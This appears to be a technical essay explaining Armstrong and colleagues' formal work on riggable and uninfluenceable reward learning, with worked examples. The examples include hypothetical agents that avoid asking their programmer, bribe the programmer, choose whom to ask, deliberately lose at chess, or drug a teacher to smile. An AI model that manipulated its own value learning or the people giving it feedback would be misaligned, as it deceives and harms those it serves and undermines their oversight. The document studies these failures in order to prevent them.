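However, R^ρ can be awkward to learn from. Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, updates its estimate of an action's value right after the action, using the reward just received. When the robot cooks the pizzas, it is still unsure which chore is right, so it would record a reward of 0.45 for that step. After it visits the cooking lever, the same step is worth 0.95. *Reward function learning* concludes that an agent learning from R^ρ has to wait until the end of the run to judge any action, as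 "Monte Carlo" methods do.

The collapse also discards information about the learning process. R^ρ scores each history only by the beliefs that history produces. It gives 0.80 to the run in which the robot cooks and then visits the cooking lever, but it does not record that cooking and switching off would have scored 0.95 by those same beliefs. Without that comparison, we can't see that the walk to the lever was a waste.

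Two very different learning processes can therefore have the same R^ρ. Suppose a designer builds a second robot and gives it the last column of the table as its reward function. This robot never learns anything about reward, because its learning process assigns probability 1 to that function after every history, whatever the robot does. Its collapsed function is the same as the first robot's, so the two robots value every plan alike and can behave identically. The second robot walks to the cooking lever because its designer decided that pizzas are worth more when the lever is set to cooking, whereas the first walks there to change what it will believe about its owner's wants.

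It might seem that one could at least be suspicious of reward functions that look like several others joined together. In *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins*, Armstrong argues that this does not work either. Suppose an AI knows that an operation would help a patient, but it may not operate without consent. A sensible reward function for it would have roughly this form:

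R(hₙ) = I_yes(hₙ) · R_operate(hₙ) + I_no(hₙ) · R_leave(hₙ)

Here I_yes is 1 if the patient consented and 0 otherwise, and I_no is the reverse. An AI with this reward function has a reason to persuade the patient to consent, which may be proper. Now suppose the AI is instead trying to find out which of R_operate and R_leave expresses what the patient wants, and it treats the patient's yes or no as conclusive. Its collapsed function is identical, but persuading the patient now interferes with the evidence.

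A designer also cannot simply forbid joined functions. For example, people want food when they are hungry but not when they are full. A designer can write this as two reward functions with a switch between them or as a single wish to eat when hungry, and both versions give every history the same score.

Rohin Shah, whose comments prompted that post, thinks that the fault lies in scoring plans by a fixed rule for updating beliefs, since an agent will then tend to choose actions that lead the rule to a reward function that is easy to maximise. Shah would have the agent maximise the reward it expects under its prior. In effect, one imagines that the right reward function is already settled, scores the plan by that function, and averages over the possibilities:

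Σ_R P(R) · Σ_hₙ P(hₙ | R, π) · R(hₙ)

For the drone with the sandwich, this gives the same answers as Dewey's rule. A drone that first finds out where the person is will earn 0.9, wherever that is. The answers differ for the robot with levers, because a lever cannot change which chore is right if that was settled before the robot moved. Cooking and then visiting the cooking lever is worth 0.80 if cooking is the right chore and −0.20 if it isn't, for an average of 0.30. The best plan is to do both chores and ignore the levers, which is worth 0.60.

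The two formulas agree for the drone because the person's location was a fact all along, and the drone's final beliefs about it are the ones Bayes' rule gives. With the levers, the robot's final beliefs are not about any such fact. R^ρ looks like an ordinary reward function in both cases, so Armstrong and colleagues look for faults in the learning process rather than in the reward function or the resulting behaviour.

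## When the agent's beliefs about reward cannot be pushed on average

A drone that checks where someone is may become more confident that they are at home, or more confident that they are at work. It cannot plan its checks so that, on average, it becomes more confident that they are at home. A robot with levers, by contrast, can plan to become certain that cooking is right. The drone's beliefs obey conservation of expected evidence, the rule that today's belief equals the average of the beliefs one expects to hold after looking. For a statement H and an observation E that may or may not occur, the proof takes two lines:

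P(H | E) · P(E) + P(H | not E) · P(not E) = P(H and E) + P(H and not E)

P(H and E) + P(H and not E) = P(H)

The first line uses the definition of conditional probability, and the second adds up the two ways in which H can be true.

In the saucepan example, the agent initially gave cooking a probability of 0.5. It had a 0.4 chance of seeing the owner reach for the saucepan, which would raise that belief to 0.75, and a 0.6 chance of not seeing it, which would lower the belief to 0.33. The average is 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.6 × 0.33 ≈ 0.5, the same as the initial belief.

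*Conservation of Expected Evidence*, an entry on the discussion site LessWrong, notes that the rule is also called the law of total expectation or the law of iterated expectations. It adds that a small chance of strong evidence one way must balance a large chance of weak evidence the other way. If an agent is 95% sure that its owner wants cooking, a truthful answer from the owner has a 95% chance of raising that confidence by 5 percentage points and a 5% chance of lowering it by 95. Armstrong relates the rule to the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's reflection principle, which says roughly that anyone who knows what their future probabilities will be should adopt them now.

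The proof takes P(H) as given, but some probabilities depend on what the agent decides to do. If H is "the pizzas will be cooked by noon", a robot can raise its probability just by deciding to cook. Once the robot has chosen a plan, its later beliefs about the pizzas will average out to the probability given that plan, but that probability differs from plan to plan. All plans share the same average only for things the agent cannot affect, such as where the person is now. A learning process can treat reward as something the agent can affect or as something it cannot.

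### Cake or death

A thought experiment from the blog post *Cake, or death!* shows what can happen when beliefs about reward break the rule. An agent considers two reward functions equally likely to be right. One gives 1 point for each cake the agent bakes, and the other gives 1 point for each person it kills. The agent can bake one cake or kill three people. It can also ask its programmer first which function is right, without losing any points, and it will treat the answer as final.

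An agent that scores plans by its present beliefs will not ask. It values one cake at 0.5 and three deaths at 1.5, so asking is worth 1 on average, while killing three people without asking is worth 1.5. The delivery robot has the same fault. Scoring each history by the beliefs the agent holds at its end fixes this, because asking is then worth (1 + 3)/2 = 2, which is more than 1.5.

But suppose the agent has worked out from earlier observations that the programmer will say "cake". Asking is now worth only 1, because the agent will bake one cake. If it doesn't ask, its beliefs stay at 50-50 and killing three people is still worth 1.5, so it kills them. Armstrong compares this to plausible deniability. If the agent could instead bake three cakes or kill one person, asking would be worth 3 and not asking would be worth 1.5, so it would give up as much as 1.5 to hear an answer it already expects.

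Nothing like this happens with an ordinary fact. An agent that trusts a thermometer and knows what it will read already knows the temperature. Armstrong proposed in 2015 that beliefs about reward should work the same way, and called the principle "conservation of expected ethics". For every candidate reward function R and every action a, including the action of not asking,

E[P(R) after the agent acts | a] = P(R) now

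The agent can still learn a great deal. If it does not know what the programmer will say, asking moves its probability that cake is right from 0.5 to either 0 or 1, and the average stays at 0.5. But if it can predict that the answer will be "cake", it must already believe that cake is right. It will then bake a cake whether or not it asks, so both plans are worth 1 and it has no reason to avoid the question.

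A commenter on *Cake, or death!* doubted that the second problem was real, since an agent that knows the programmer would say "cake" seems to have all the evidence it needs. The answer was that the example defines a possible world by what actually happens in it, so a world where the agent never asks contains no statement from the programmer. The commenter replied that the problem seems to go away if a world also specifies what the programmer would have said.

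Armstrong found that an agent that satisfies conservation of expected ethics can still have a reason to avoid evidence, when that evidence mixes facts with values. Suppose the agent can make three of one thing or one of another, and each is equally likely to be the right thing to make. Just before it acts, it will learn which is the easy one, meaning the one it can make three of. If it hears nothing else, it will make three of the easy thing, for an expected value of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If a reliable source offers to tell it that the hard thing is the right one, listening would lead it to make one of the hard thing, which is worth only 1, so it prefers not to listen.

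Listening does not change the agent's average belief in cake, which stays at 0.5 because cake is as likely to be hard as easy. It does change what the agent will believe if a particular fact turns out to be true. If cake is easy, an agent that listened will give cake a probability of 0, and one that did not will give it 0.5. Armstrong therefore strengthened the principle to cover beliefs conditional on any fact F:

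E[P(R | F) after the agent acts | a] = P(R | F) now

Armstrong did not know how to design an agent that satisfies this version, and thought the version might be too strong to be useful unless it covered only certain facts.

### The definition of unriggable

Armstrong and colleagues put the requirement in terms of reward functions instead of probabilities. Reward functions can be averaged like numbers, since ½R₁ + ½R₂ is the function that gives each history the average of its two scores. The expected reward function after a complete history is

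e_ρ(hₙ) = Σ_R P(R | hₙ, ρ) · R

This is a reward function, so it can score any history, including ones that did not happen, whereas R^ρ gives hₙ a single score.

A learning process ρ is unriggable for a prior ξ if, after every history hₘ, the average

Σ_hₙ P(hₙ | hₘ, π, ξ) · e_ρ(hₙ)

is the same for all policies π. Otherwise it is riggable.

The robot with levers has a riggable process because one policy is certain to end with the cooking function and another with the washing function. The robot whose owner will name the chore has an unriggable process if it considers the two answers equally likely. Visiting the owner leads to each function half the time, and staying away leaves the robot with an equal mix of the two, so the average is the same.

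With only two candidates, the expected reward function determines the probability of each, so keeping that function constant also keeps the probabilities constant. With more candidates, the 2020 definition is less strict than conservation of expected ethics. Suppose a third candidate rewards cooking and washing at half their usual rates, which makes it the average of the other two. An action that moved the agent from 50-50 between the first two to certainty about the third would change all three probabilities, but not the expected reward function or the value of any plan.

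The learning process is also unriggable for the agent that would rather not hear which option is right, provided it must decide whether to listen before it learns which option is easy. Whether or not it listens, its expected reward function is an equal mix of the cake reward and the death reward. Unriggability stops an agent from pushing its average beliefs about reward in one direction, but the agent may still prefer one source of evidence to another.

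In 2018, Armstrong had defined unriggable differently, as both "Bayesian" and independent of policy. Bayesian means that the agent's current probability for each reward function equals the average of its later ones. Since ρ could depend on the agent's policy in those posts, a process could have either property without the other. For example, the rule for the robot with levers is independent of policy but not Bayesian, because a robot on its way to the cooking lever still gives cooking a probability of one half when it knows that this will soon be 1. The rule becomes Bayesian if it gives cooking a probability of 1 from the start whenever the robot's policy leads to the cooking lever, but then the robot's beliefs depend on its policy. No rule with both properties can give the same final beliefs as the original rule.

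The 2018 definition requires beliefs partway through the run, which not every learning algorithm provides. In 2017, Armstrong had treated these intermediate beliefs as optional, calling them a "reward learning prior" that estimates what the agent will believe at the end. The 2020 definition uses only the final beliefs. If they pass the test, the average above doesn't depend on the policy, so it can serve as the expected reward function after the incomplete history hₘ, written e_ρ(hₘ).

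These expected reward functions form a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value is its present one. For every history hₘ and every action a,

Σ_o P(o | hₘa, ξ) · e_ρ(hₘao) = e_ρ(hₘ)

To see why, take any policy whose next action is a. Under that policy, the average at the end of the run is e_ρ(hₘ), as it is under every policy. Calculating the same average in two stages, first over the next observation o and then over the rest of the run, gives the sum on the left.

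A gambler's money in a series of fair bets is also a martingale. The gambler can choose how much to bet, but no betting strategy changes the average amount they end up with. An agent with an unriggable process can likewise choose how much to learn about its reward, but it cannot shift its beliefs on average. Conversely, if the equation holds for every action after every history, the process is unriggable, so unriggability can be checked step by step without comparing whole policies.

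### Asking one of two parents

Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the definition with a child who is unsure whether to become a banker or a doctor. The child asks one parent and takes the answer as final. The child therefore takes one action, asking the mother (M) or the father (F), and receives one observation, "banker" (B) or "doctor" (D). The possible complete histories are MB, MD, FB and FD. The learning process gives the banker reward function R_B probability 1 after MB and FB, and the doctor reward function R_D probability 1 after MD and FD.

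Reward comes more easily to bankers in this example, so R_B assigns every history a reward of 10 and R_D assigns every history 1. There are four possible environments, one for each combination of the parents' answers. In μ_BD, the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor".

Suppose first that the child considers all four environments equally likely. The mother says "banker" in two of them and "doctor" in the other two, so if the child asks her, the average of the expected reward function is

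½R_B + ½R_D

The father also says "banker" in two of the four, so asking him or choosing a parent at random gives the same average, and the process is therefore unriggable. Under the learned reward function, either choice is worth ½ × 10 + ½ × 1 = 5.5.

Suppose the child knows that the environment is μ_BD. Asking the mother gives R_B for certain, which is worth 10, and asking the father gives R_D, which is worth 1. The process is now riggable. Armstrong and colleagues say it is not really learning, because the child chooses a career by choosing whom to ask.

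The rule for interpreting the answers is the same in both cases, and only the prior ξ differs. If the mother says "banker" with probability p and the father with probability q, the expected reward function is pR_B + (1 − p)R_D after asking her and qR_B + (1 − q)R_D after asking him. The process is unriggable exactly when p = q, whether or not the parents tend to agree. Even a small difference between p and q gives the child a reason to prefer one parent. With p = 0.6 and q = 0.5, asking the mother is worth 6.4 and asking the father is worth 5.5.

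Extra information can therefore make an unriggable process riggable. Suppose the four environments are again equally likely, but the child overhears the parents talking and learns what each would say. The child can now ask whichever parent will say "banker", and at least one of them will in three of the four environments. This policy gives an average of ¾R_B + ¼R_D, worth 7.75, while always asking the mother still gives ½R_B + ½R_D, worth 5.5.

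### When two ways of scoring agree

Armstrong's defended value function uses the agent's beliefs at the end of the run to evaluate the reward from every step, while the volatile one uses the agent's beliefs at that step. For the robot with levers, maximizing one led to a very different plan from maximizing the other. But Armstrong proved in 2018 that when the learning process is unriggable, the two functions differ only by a constant that no future action can change.

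Suppose the agent has reached history hₘ and is considering a policy π. Take one candidate R and one future step t, with t > m. The defended function gives the reward r_R(hₜ) an expected contribution of

Σ_hₜ P(hₜ | hₘ, π) · r_R(hₜ) · [ Σ_hₙ P(hₙ | hₜ, π) · P(R | hₙ) ]

The expression in square brackets is the agent's final belief in R, averaged over all the ways the run could continue from hₜ. For a Bayesian process, that average equals P(R | hₜ), the agent's belief in R at step t. Replacing the brackets with P(R | hₜ) gives what the volatile function counts, so the two functions count every future step the same way.

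For a step that has already happened, the reward r_R(hₜ) is a fixed number. The defended function multiplies it by the average final belief, which is now P(R | hₘ), and the volatile function multiplies it by P(R | hₜ). Adding up over past steps and candidates, the difference is

Σ_t≤m Σ_R [P(R | hₘ) − P(R | hₜ)] · r_R(hₜ)

The difference between the two functions depends only on the history so far and the agent's beliefs about it. Neither depends on the policy, so the difference is the same for every policy. At the start of the run there are no past steps, so the two functions are equal.

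Suppose the robot with an owner cooks the pizzas first. That step earns 0.95 under the cooking function and −0.05 under the washing function, so the volatile function gives it 0.45. If the robot then visits the owner and hears "cook", the step's value under the defended function is 0.95, or 0.50 more. If it hears "wash", the value is −0.05, or 0.50 less. The robot considers the two answers equally likely, so these differences cancel in expectation before the visit. They don't cancel for the robot with levers, because it can make sure it ends up with the belief that favours cooking.

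As a result, past reward no longer affects the agent's choices. Unlike a walk to the cooking lever, a visit to the owner is as likely to make the cooked pizzas count for less as for more, so the agent gains nothing by using the visit to justify pizzas it has already cooked. An agent that ignores past reward, such as the future-regarding one, therefore chooses the same plans as the defended and volatile agents.

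The change-averse agent, which uses its present beliefs, may still choose differently. When the cake-or-death agent does not know what the programmer will say, its learning process is unriggable, but it still refuses to ask because it scores plans by its present beliefs. An unriggable learning process is therefore not enough if the agent scores plans badly. In 2015, Armstrong accordingly required both that the agent judge its future actions by its future values and that it be unable to profit from manipulating how those values change.

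Step-by-step methods such as Q-learning, which failed with the levers, also work again. With an unriggable process, the robot can use

Σ_R P(R | hₜ) · r_R(hₜ)

as the reward for step t and never revise it. This is an ordinary reward function on histories, and maximising its sum leads to the same plans as waiting until the end of the run. The method still has to keep track of the agent's beliefs about reward, since the same action can bring a different reward once those beliefs change.

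An agent of this kind asks about its reward only when the answer will help it choose better actions. Going to ask the owner first and then doing the right chore takes five penalised turns and is worth 0.75 if the answer is "cook" and 0.25 if it is "wash", an average of 0.50. Doing both chores without asking takes three penalised turns and is worth 0.60, so the robot does not ask.

A designer may want an agent to be more curious than this, at least early on, but Armstrong warns that a bonus for learning about values would give the agent a reason to influence what it learns. An agent rewarded for knowing its values may avoid someone who is likely to disagree with the people it has already asked, because that person could make it less certain.

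### A prior and an update that can still be rigged

Suppose an agent starts at 50-50 between cake and death, and updates on what the programmer says. In a comment under *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins*, Armstrong points out that this looks Bayesian because it has a prior and an update rule, but it is entirely riggable.

Suppose the programmer will answer correctly if left alone, but if bribed will say "death" 90% of the time, whichever option is right. The agent treats any answer as conclusive. It can again bake one cake or kill three people, so an honest question is worth 2. Bribing the programmer is worth 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8, so the agent would give up as much as 0.8 to do it. The bribe raises the agent's expected probability that "death" is the right answer from 0.5 to 0.9.

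The agent uses two contradictory sets of probabilities. When it interprets the answer, it assumes that the programmer says "death" only if death is right, which has a probability of 50%. When it predicts the answer, it expects "death" with 90% probability. The proof of conservation of expected evidence uses a single probability distribution P, so it does not apply here.

An agent with one consistent set of probabilities would take the bribe into account when it heard the answer. A bribed programmer is equally likely to say "death" whether death or cake is right, so the answer is not evidence and the agent's belief stays at 0.5. Killing three people would then be worth 1.5, less than the 2 it expects from an honest question, so it has no reason to offer a bribe. The choice model's likelihoods therefore have to reflect what the agent has just done to the person.

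Bribes are easy to recognise, but Armstrong also lists subtler methods, such as asking a leading question, choosing whom to ask, or waiting until the person is tired. If the choice model leaves out any of these effects, the agent can push its own beliefs about reward.

Rohin Shah describes the fault in terms of a "controller", which chooses the actions, and an "estimator", which infers the reward. The controller can trick the estimator if it has information the estimator lacks, such as what the bribe will do. In an assistance game, a person and an agent share a reward function that only the person knows at the start. Shah argued under the same post that the best policy in such a game cannot rig the learning process relative to the game's prior, but added that a bad prior or update rule could still cause other problems.

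Armstrong agreed that there is no rigging if the prior and the updates concern things the agent cannot influence. Whether the agent can influence what the programmer's answer is about depends on what the designer means by "right". If death was already right or wrong before anyone spoke, a more accurate choice model will stop the agent from gaining by the bribe. If the programmer's answer makes an option right, the bribe changes which option is right, and even an agent with consistent beliefs has a reason to pay it.

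## Treating the reward function as a fact about the environment

Bayes' rule lets an agent learn about something that is already true or false. It therefore applies when a programmer's answer reports which option was already right, but not when the answer makes an option right. Armstrong and colleagues turn this into a condition on learning processes. They call a process uninfluenceable if each possible environment determines how likely each reward function is to be correct, and the agent only learns which environment it is in.

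They write η for the rule that gives these probabilities, so P(R | η, μ) is the probability that R is the right reward function in environment μ. The agent never sees μ directly, but its history is evidence about μ. Combining the two gives

P(R | hₙ) = Σ_μ P(R | η, μ) · P(μ | hₙ, ξ)

The last factor is the agent's belief that it is in environment μ, which the agent computes from its prior ξ by Bayes' rule. A learning process ρ is uninfluenceable for ξ if some η makes this formula agree with ρ for every reward function and every complete history that can occur.

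The example of the owner who reaches for a saucepan fits the formula. In one environment the owner wants cooking, in the other the owner wants washing, and η assigns each environment the reward function its owner wants. When the agent sees the owner reach for the saucepan, its belief in the cooking environment rises to 0.75, and so does its belief in the cooking reward function. The choice model is now part of each environment's description, so updating on it needs no more justification than updating on any other fact.

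An environment μ also specifies what the agent would observe after actions it never takes, so the answer an unbribed programmer would give if asked is a fact about μ. If η makes cake the right choice in every environment where that answer would be "cake", the cake-or-death agent no longer has a reason to avoid asking.

Armstrong's 2017 post *Uninfluenceable learning agents* gave an earlier version of the definition, in which the hidden state of the world at the start of the run fixed the reward function. The 2020 version replaces that initial state with the whole environment.

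### Two causal diagrams

Armstrong and colleagues also show the difference with two causal diagrams, in which an arrow from A to B means that B may depend directly on A. In both diagrams, arrows run from the policy to every action and from the environment to every observation. The actions and observations make up the complete history, and the final reward depends on that history and on the reward function.

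In the diagram for learning processes in general, the reward function depends on the complete history. This creates a path from the agent's policy to its reward function:

policy → actions → complete history → reward function → reward

In the diagram for an uninfluenceable process, the reward function depends on the environment instead:

environment → reward function → reward

policy → actions → complete history → reward

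The policy does not affect the reward function, though it still affects the reward, as it should, since a robot earns its reward by cooking pizzas. The history is evidence about the reward function because the environment affects both.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) uses similar diagrams but places the person's intended reward function outside the environment. It also divides observations into states, which the reward function scores, and data, which give the agent information about the reward function. Armstrong (2020) argues in *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms* that this is mostly a difference in how the variables are classified. The agent has no direct access to either the environment or the person's reward function, so it can treat the reward function as another unknown part of the environment.

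### Parents who agree and parents who may not

The child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and takes the answer as final, can have either an influenceable or an uninfluenceable process. Suppose first that the parents are sure to agree, and that μ_BB (both say "banker") and μ_DD (both say "doctor") each have probability ½. Let η assign the banker function R_B to μ_BB and the doctor function R_D to μ_DD. Hearing "banker" from either parent leaves only μ_BB possible, so the formula gives R_B probability 1. Hearing "doctor" leaves only μ_DD, so it gives R_D probability 1. These results match the child's rules for interpreting the answers, so the process is uninfluenceable.

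If all four pairs of answers are equally likely, the process is still unriggable, but Armstrong and colleagues prove by contradiction that it is influenceable. They assume that a suitable η exists and consider μ_BD, where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor".

1. If the mother says "banker", μ_BB and μ_BD are equally likely, and the child is certain of R_B. The formula therefore requires ½P(R_B | η, μ_BB) + ½P(R_B | η, μ_BD) = 1. Neither probability can exceed 1, so P(R_B | η, μ_BD) = 1.
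2. If the father says "doctor", μ_BD and μ_DD are equally likely, and the child is certain of R_D. By the same reasoning, P(R_D | η, μ_BD) = 1, so P(R_B | η, μ_BD) = 0.

The same probability would have to be both 1 and 0, so no such η exists. In μ_BD, no fact about the environment makes one career right, because the answer depends on whom the child asks.

The contradiction arises whenever μ_BD is possible, however unlikely. If μ_BD and μ_DB each have a probability of 1%, the child is equally likely to hear "banker" from either parent, so the process is unriggable. It is still influenceable because the parents might disagree.

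### Why an uninfluenceable process is unriggable

An agent cannot change which environment it is in. Its beliefs about μ therefore obey conservation of expected evidence, whatever policy it follows:

Σ_hₙ P(hₙ | hₘ, π, ξ) · P(μ | hₙ, ξ) = P(μ | hₘ, ξ)

To find the agent's average final belief in a reward function R, we multiply both sides by P(R | η, μ) and add up over environments. For an uninfluenceable process, the left side becomes the average final belief, so

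Σ_hₙ P(hₙ | hₘ, π, ξ) · P(R | hₙ, ρ) = Σ_μ P(R | η, μ) · P(μ | hₘ, ξ)

The policy π does not appear on the right-hand side, so no policy can change the average. This holds for each candidate reward function separately, which is more than unriggability requires.

The argument also works for any prior, so an agent that keeps the same η can receive extra information without its learning process becoming riggable. *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* illustrates this with a child who finds the mother's diary. If the parents have agreed on a career, the diary is as good evidence of the father's answer as of the mother's. If their answers are independent, reading the diary makes the process riggable, just as overhearing the parents did.

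*Uninfluenceable learning agents* describes uninfluenceability as being unriggable in all background information about the universe. It traces the idea back to the agent that could make more of the easy option than the hard one, and preferred not to hear that the hard one was right. If the learning process were uninfluenceable, an agent that knew what the reliable source would say would already have ruled out every environment in which the easy option was right. It would then make one of the hard option whether or not it listened to the source.

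### An unriggable process turned upside down

The same post gives a simple example of what an agent can do when the learning process is unriggable but influenceable. The agent can wait for a person to confirm which of two reward functions is correct, or it can choose one at random. The two reward functions are equally likely either way, so a rule that treats either result as final is unriggable. If waiting takes time, the agent will prefer to choose at random.

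The household robot would do the same if it could flip a coin where it stood and treat the result as its owner's answer. It would spend one turn flipping the coin, then do the chore the coin picked. The robot values this plan at 0.90 or 0.40, depending on the result, for an average of 0.65. It values doing both chores at 0.60 and going to ask the owner at 0.50, so it flips the coin. But the result is unrelated to what the owner wants, so the robot does the wrong chore half the time. Scored by what the owner wants, the plan is worth 0.275 on average.

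Armstrong and colleagues use a game of chess to show that the agent can also reverse what it was supposed to learn. A coin flip decides whether the agent will play white, with a reward of 1 if white wins, or black, with a reward of 1 if black wins. Before the flip, the agent can take an action that swaps the two reward functions but not the sides, so that it will be rewarded if its opponent wins.

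This process is unriggable because the agent has a 50% chance of being rewarded for a white victory whether it leaves the reward functions alone, when that reward requires heads, or swaps them, when it requires tails. But losing a game on purpose is much easier than winning one. If the opponent is equally good and we ignore draws, an agent that tries to win will earn about 0.5 on average, while one that makes the swap and loses on purpose can earn nearly 1. The agent will therefore make the swap and try to lose, even though the designer wanted a chess player.

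No η can produce this process, because η cannot depend on what the agent does. In the environment where the coin lands heads, a white victory would have to be the right goal if the agent does nothing and the wrong goal if the agent makes the swap.

In a comment under Armstrong's comparison of the formalisms, Ryan Carey suggested an analogy with medical treatment. A drug that helps half of all patients and harms the other half equally has no effect on average, although it affects everyone who takes it. Similarly, the swap changes the agent's reward function however the coin lands, but the changes average to zero. Unriggability requires the average effect to be zero, while uninfluenceability requires no effect in any individual case.

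### The partial converse

Despite these examples, an unriggable process is always equivalent, in a limited sense, to an uninfluenceable one. Theorem 4 of the 2020 paper starts from any learning process ρ that is unriggable for a prior ξ. It proves that there is another learning process ρ′, and another prior ξ′ over a possibly different set of environments, such that

- ξ′ gives every observation the same probability as ξ does, after every history and action;
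- ρ′ gives the same expected reward function as ρ after every complete history;
- ρ′ is uninfluenceable for ξ′.

The new set can always consist of all the deterministic environments, in which the agent's actions determine what it will observe. There are usually many more of these than histories. With two actions, two observations and two steps, there are 16 complete histories but 64 deterministic environments. So there are many ways to choose a reward function for each environment that produce the required averages.

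The proof builds ξ′ by treating the observation after each possible sequence of actions as a separate random draw, with the probabilities that ξ gives. It then measures how much each observation changes the expected reward function:

τ(hₘao) = e_ρ(hₘao) − e_ρ(hₘ)

Because ρ is unriggable, these changes average to zero over the possible observations o, whatever the action a. The reward function for an environment μ is the initial expected reward function plus all the changes that would occur in μ, including those after actions the agent never takes:

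η′(μ) = e_ρ(h₀) + the sum of τ over every sequence of actions in μ

After a complete history hₙ, the agent knows the changes along the path it took, and these add up to e_ρ(hₙ) − e_ρ(h₀). It does not know the changes on other paths, but their average is zero. Its expected reward function under ρ′ is therefore e_ρ(hₙ), the same as under ρ.

In the career example with four equally likely environments, the initial expected reward function is ½R_B + ½R_D. Hearing "banker" from either parent adds ½R_B − ½R_D, and hearing "doctor" subtracts the same amount. In μ_BB, both parents would say "banker", so we add this amount twice and get 3/2 R_B − 1/2 R_D. The table gives the result for each environment, with scores based on 10 for R_B and 1 for R_D. It also includes a second assignment that Armstrong and colleagues show works equally well.

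| Environment | Constructed reward function | Score | Another assignment | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| μ_BB | 3/2 R_B − 1/2 R_D | 14.5 | 2R_B | 20 |
| μ_BD | 1/2 R_B + 1/2 R_D | 5.5 | 0 | 0 |
| μ_DB | 1/2 R_B + 1/2 R_D | 5.5 | 0 | 0 |
| μ_DD | 3/2 R_D − 1/2 R_B | −3.5 | 2R_D | 2 |

If the mother says "banker", the child is equally likely to be in μ_BB or μ_BD. The average of their constructed reward functions is

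½(3/2 R_B − 1/2 R_D) + ½(1/2 R_B + 1/2 R_D) = R_B

as it should be. The scores agree too, since the average of 14.5 and 5.5 is 10.

The function for μ_BB penalises the child for succeeding as a doctor, although neither parent suggested that medicine was bad. *Probabilities, weights, sums* explains why such combinations are allowed. An agent told to maximise ½R₁ + ½R₂ can read each ½ as a probability or as a weight. If it will learn nothing more about its reward, its plans are the same either way. They are also the same if it gives equal probability to 3/2 R₁ − 1/2 R₂ and 3/2 R₂ − 1/2 R₁, because the average of these is also ½R₁ + ½R₂.

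The equivalence therefore covers the expected reward function but not the beliefs about it. After the mother says "banker", the original process assigns probability 1 to R_B, while the constructed one assigns probability 1/2 to each of two other functions whose average is R_B. Every plan has the same expected value under both processes, so they lead to the same optimal behaviour.

Changing the prior can sometimes avoid the odd reward functions. In *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable*, a ghost has an opinion about the child's career and will possess whichever parent the child asks. There are only two environments, one for each possible opinion, and the ordinary functions R_B and R_D are enough. The child can ask only one parent, so every observation is as likely with the ghost as without it.

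The chess example can be reinterpreted in a similar way. Suppose the coin's result depends on the agent's action, and there are two equally likely environments. In one, the coin lands heads if the agent does nothing and tails if it makes the swap. In the other, the results are reversed. Each result still has a probability of ½ after either action. But in the first environment the agent is always rewarded for a white victory, and in the second always for a black one, so the process is now uninfluenceable. The agent still makes the swap, because doing so now gives it the side that it wants to lose. The theorem lets us describe the agent as learning a fact, but it does not improve the agent's behaviour.

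The theorem sometimes requires environments that could not exist. Suppose the parents write down their answers, the child chooses whom to ask, and the child then sees both answers. The child knows which of the four environments it is in, so no reward function for μ_BD can be right both for a child who chose the mother and for one who chose the father. The theorem still applies, but it requires 12 more environments in which the child's choice changes what the parents have already written. Each of the 16 environments has probability 1/16, and the impossible effects cancel out in the predictions.

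### Whether a person's wants are such a fact

The condition is hard to meet for an agent in the real world. *Reward function learning* warns that processes based on human feedback are generally influenceable and riggable, because the agent's actions affect the feedback. Armstrong and colleagues add that a process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while it runs. To avoid this, a designer has to work out a great deal in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". *Reward function learning* does not reject feedback on these grounds, and suggests that a little rigging may be acceptable in exchange for other good qualities.

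It is also unclear whether such a fact exists. Armstrong doubts that anything in the universe corresponds to "our preferences" in a way that would let a designer simply point an AI at it. One commenter on *Uninfluenceable learning agents* thought that many everyday wants, such as having a nice time, probably exist from the start, but that wants about the distant future do not exist in enough detail to act on. Another objected that wants about the distant future are already implicit in the algorithm that a person's brain runs. The reply was that the algorithm may produce such wants after long reflection, but they cannot have caused the person's earlier behaviour, so an agent should not expect to infer them from that behaviour. A designer could let η refer to what the person would conclude under certain conditions, but would then have to choose the conditions.

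### What the condition does not guarantee

Even if a process is uninfluenceable, η may be a terrible rule. It could assign the same reward function to every environment, in which case the agent never learns anything. A commenter on *Learning and manipulating learning* described an agent that is always certain it should maximise how much its teacher smiles. The agent cannot influence its reward function, but it has a strong incentive to give the teacher drugs that cause smiling. The commenter concluded that the condition does not live up to its name without further constraints to protect the person's mind. This is a fair complaint about the name, but the definition only covers how an agent learns its reward function, and this agent had a bad one from the beginning.

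An agent can also learn exactly what a person wants and then do the opposite. Swapping the cooking and washing reward functions in η leaves the process uninfluenceable, because what the owner wants still determines the reward function.

In another of Armstrong's examples, the household robot can ask either an adult, or an infant who answers at random. If it treats the first answer as final, the process is unriggable but influenceable, for the same reason as with the two parents. "Do what the adult wants" is uninfluenceable, but so is "do what the infant says", because the infant's answer is a fact about the environment and uninfluenceability does not require that fact to be relevant.

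*Learning and manipulating learning* makes the same point with a puzzle about two guards, one who always lies and one who always tells the truth. An AI wants to know whether people prefer cake or death. If it immediately asks a guard at random and believes the answer, it is validly learning, although what it learns may be the opposite of the truth. A more careful AI first works out which guard is truthful, and accepts that guard's answer only once it is certain. This is not a proper learning process, because the AI can manipulate it. If the AI is nearly sure that the truthful guard will say "cake", and death is easier to provide, it can stop investigating before it has to commit itself, or force the guard to say "death".

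The condition also doesn't limit how an agent gets its information. Everitt and colleagues analysed agents that apply Bayes' rule directly to the person's intended reward function. They assumed that the person's data affect the world only through the agent, carry no information about how the world works, and do not themselves earn reward. Under these assumptions, such an agent's only reason to interfere with the data is to make them more informative. It therefore has no reason to bribe the person for a convenient answer, but it might still interrogate them by force to get a true one.

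## What an agent does when it can steer its own learning

The household robot with two levers had a riggable learning process, so its best plan ended with walking to the cooking lever. It would have earned 0.15 more under either reward function if it had instead switched off after cooking.

Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty. A policy π′ sacrifices reward with certainty to another policy π, after a history hₘ, if

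R(hₙ) > R(h′ₙ)

for every candidate reward function R, every complete history hₙ that could follow under π, and every complete history h′ₙ that could follow under π′. The worst result of π therefore beats the best result of π′, whichever candidate does the scoring. This is a strict definition. A policy that does worse in 99 runs out of 100 does not meet it if the last run could turn out equally well.

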